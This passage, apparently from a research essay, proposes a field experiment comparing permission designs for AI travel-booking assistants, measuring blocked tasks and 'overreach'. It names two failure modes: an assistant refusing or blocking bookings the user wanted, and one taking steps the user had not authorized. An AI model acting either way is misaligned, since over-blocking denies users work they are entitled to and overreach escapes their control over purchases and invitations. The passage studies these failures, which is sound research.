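The method covers the payment and the invitation, where a mistake would do the most harm. It doesn't limit what the assistant reads beforehand. A user who wants the assistant to act while they are away can't rely on this method and has to state conditions in advance, which raises the same difficulties as the sold-out nonstop flight.

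### An experiment with real trips

None of these experiments followed people through a real trip. El Helou and colleagues had no users, Huang and colleagues left questions unanswered, and the participants in Wu and colleagues' study trained a hypothetical assistant.

A better experiment would recruit people already planning to travel at their own expense and randomly assign them to one of four arrangements: strict limits taken from the request, the same limits with a question when something doesn't fit, a trusted screen for making choices, or broad access with approval of purchases. It would rely on real disruptions, such as sold-out flights and rescheduled meetings, instead of staging them. Participants would record what they wanted at the start and whenever they changed their minds, so nobody would have to reconstruct it later.

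The researchers would count blocked tasks, where the assistant couldn't take a step the user wanted, and overreach, where it took a step the user hadn't authorized at the time. They would need both counts, since an assistant that refused everything would have no overreach. They should also record the number of questions, how long people took to answer, and any fare that rose in the meantime. Each group would need about 140 trips to distinguish an overreach rate of 5% from one of 15% by the usual statistical standards.

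The most useful figure would be how often people came to want a ticket that broke their first request. If that happened on one trip in 50, strict limits would rarely block a booking the user wanted, and Sharma and colleagues would have good reason to treat ambiguity as a side issue. If it happened on one trip in three, limits fixed at the start would block too many good bookings, and the choosing screen or a well-timed question would be the better design. The researchers should report flights and invitations separately, because a user may reconsider the departure time several times but never reconsider whether to invite Ana.
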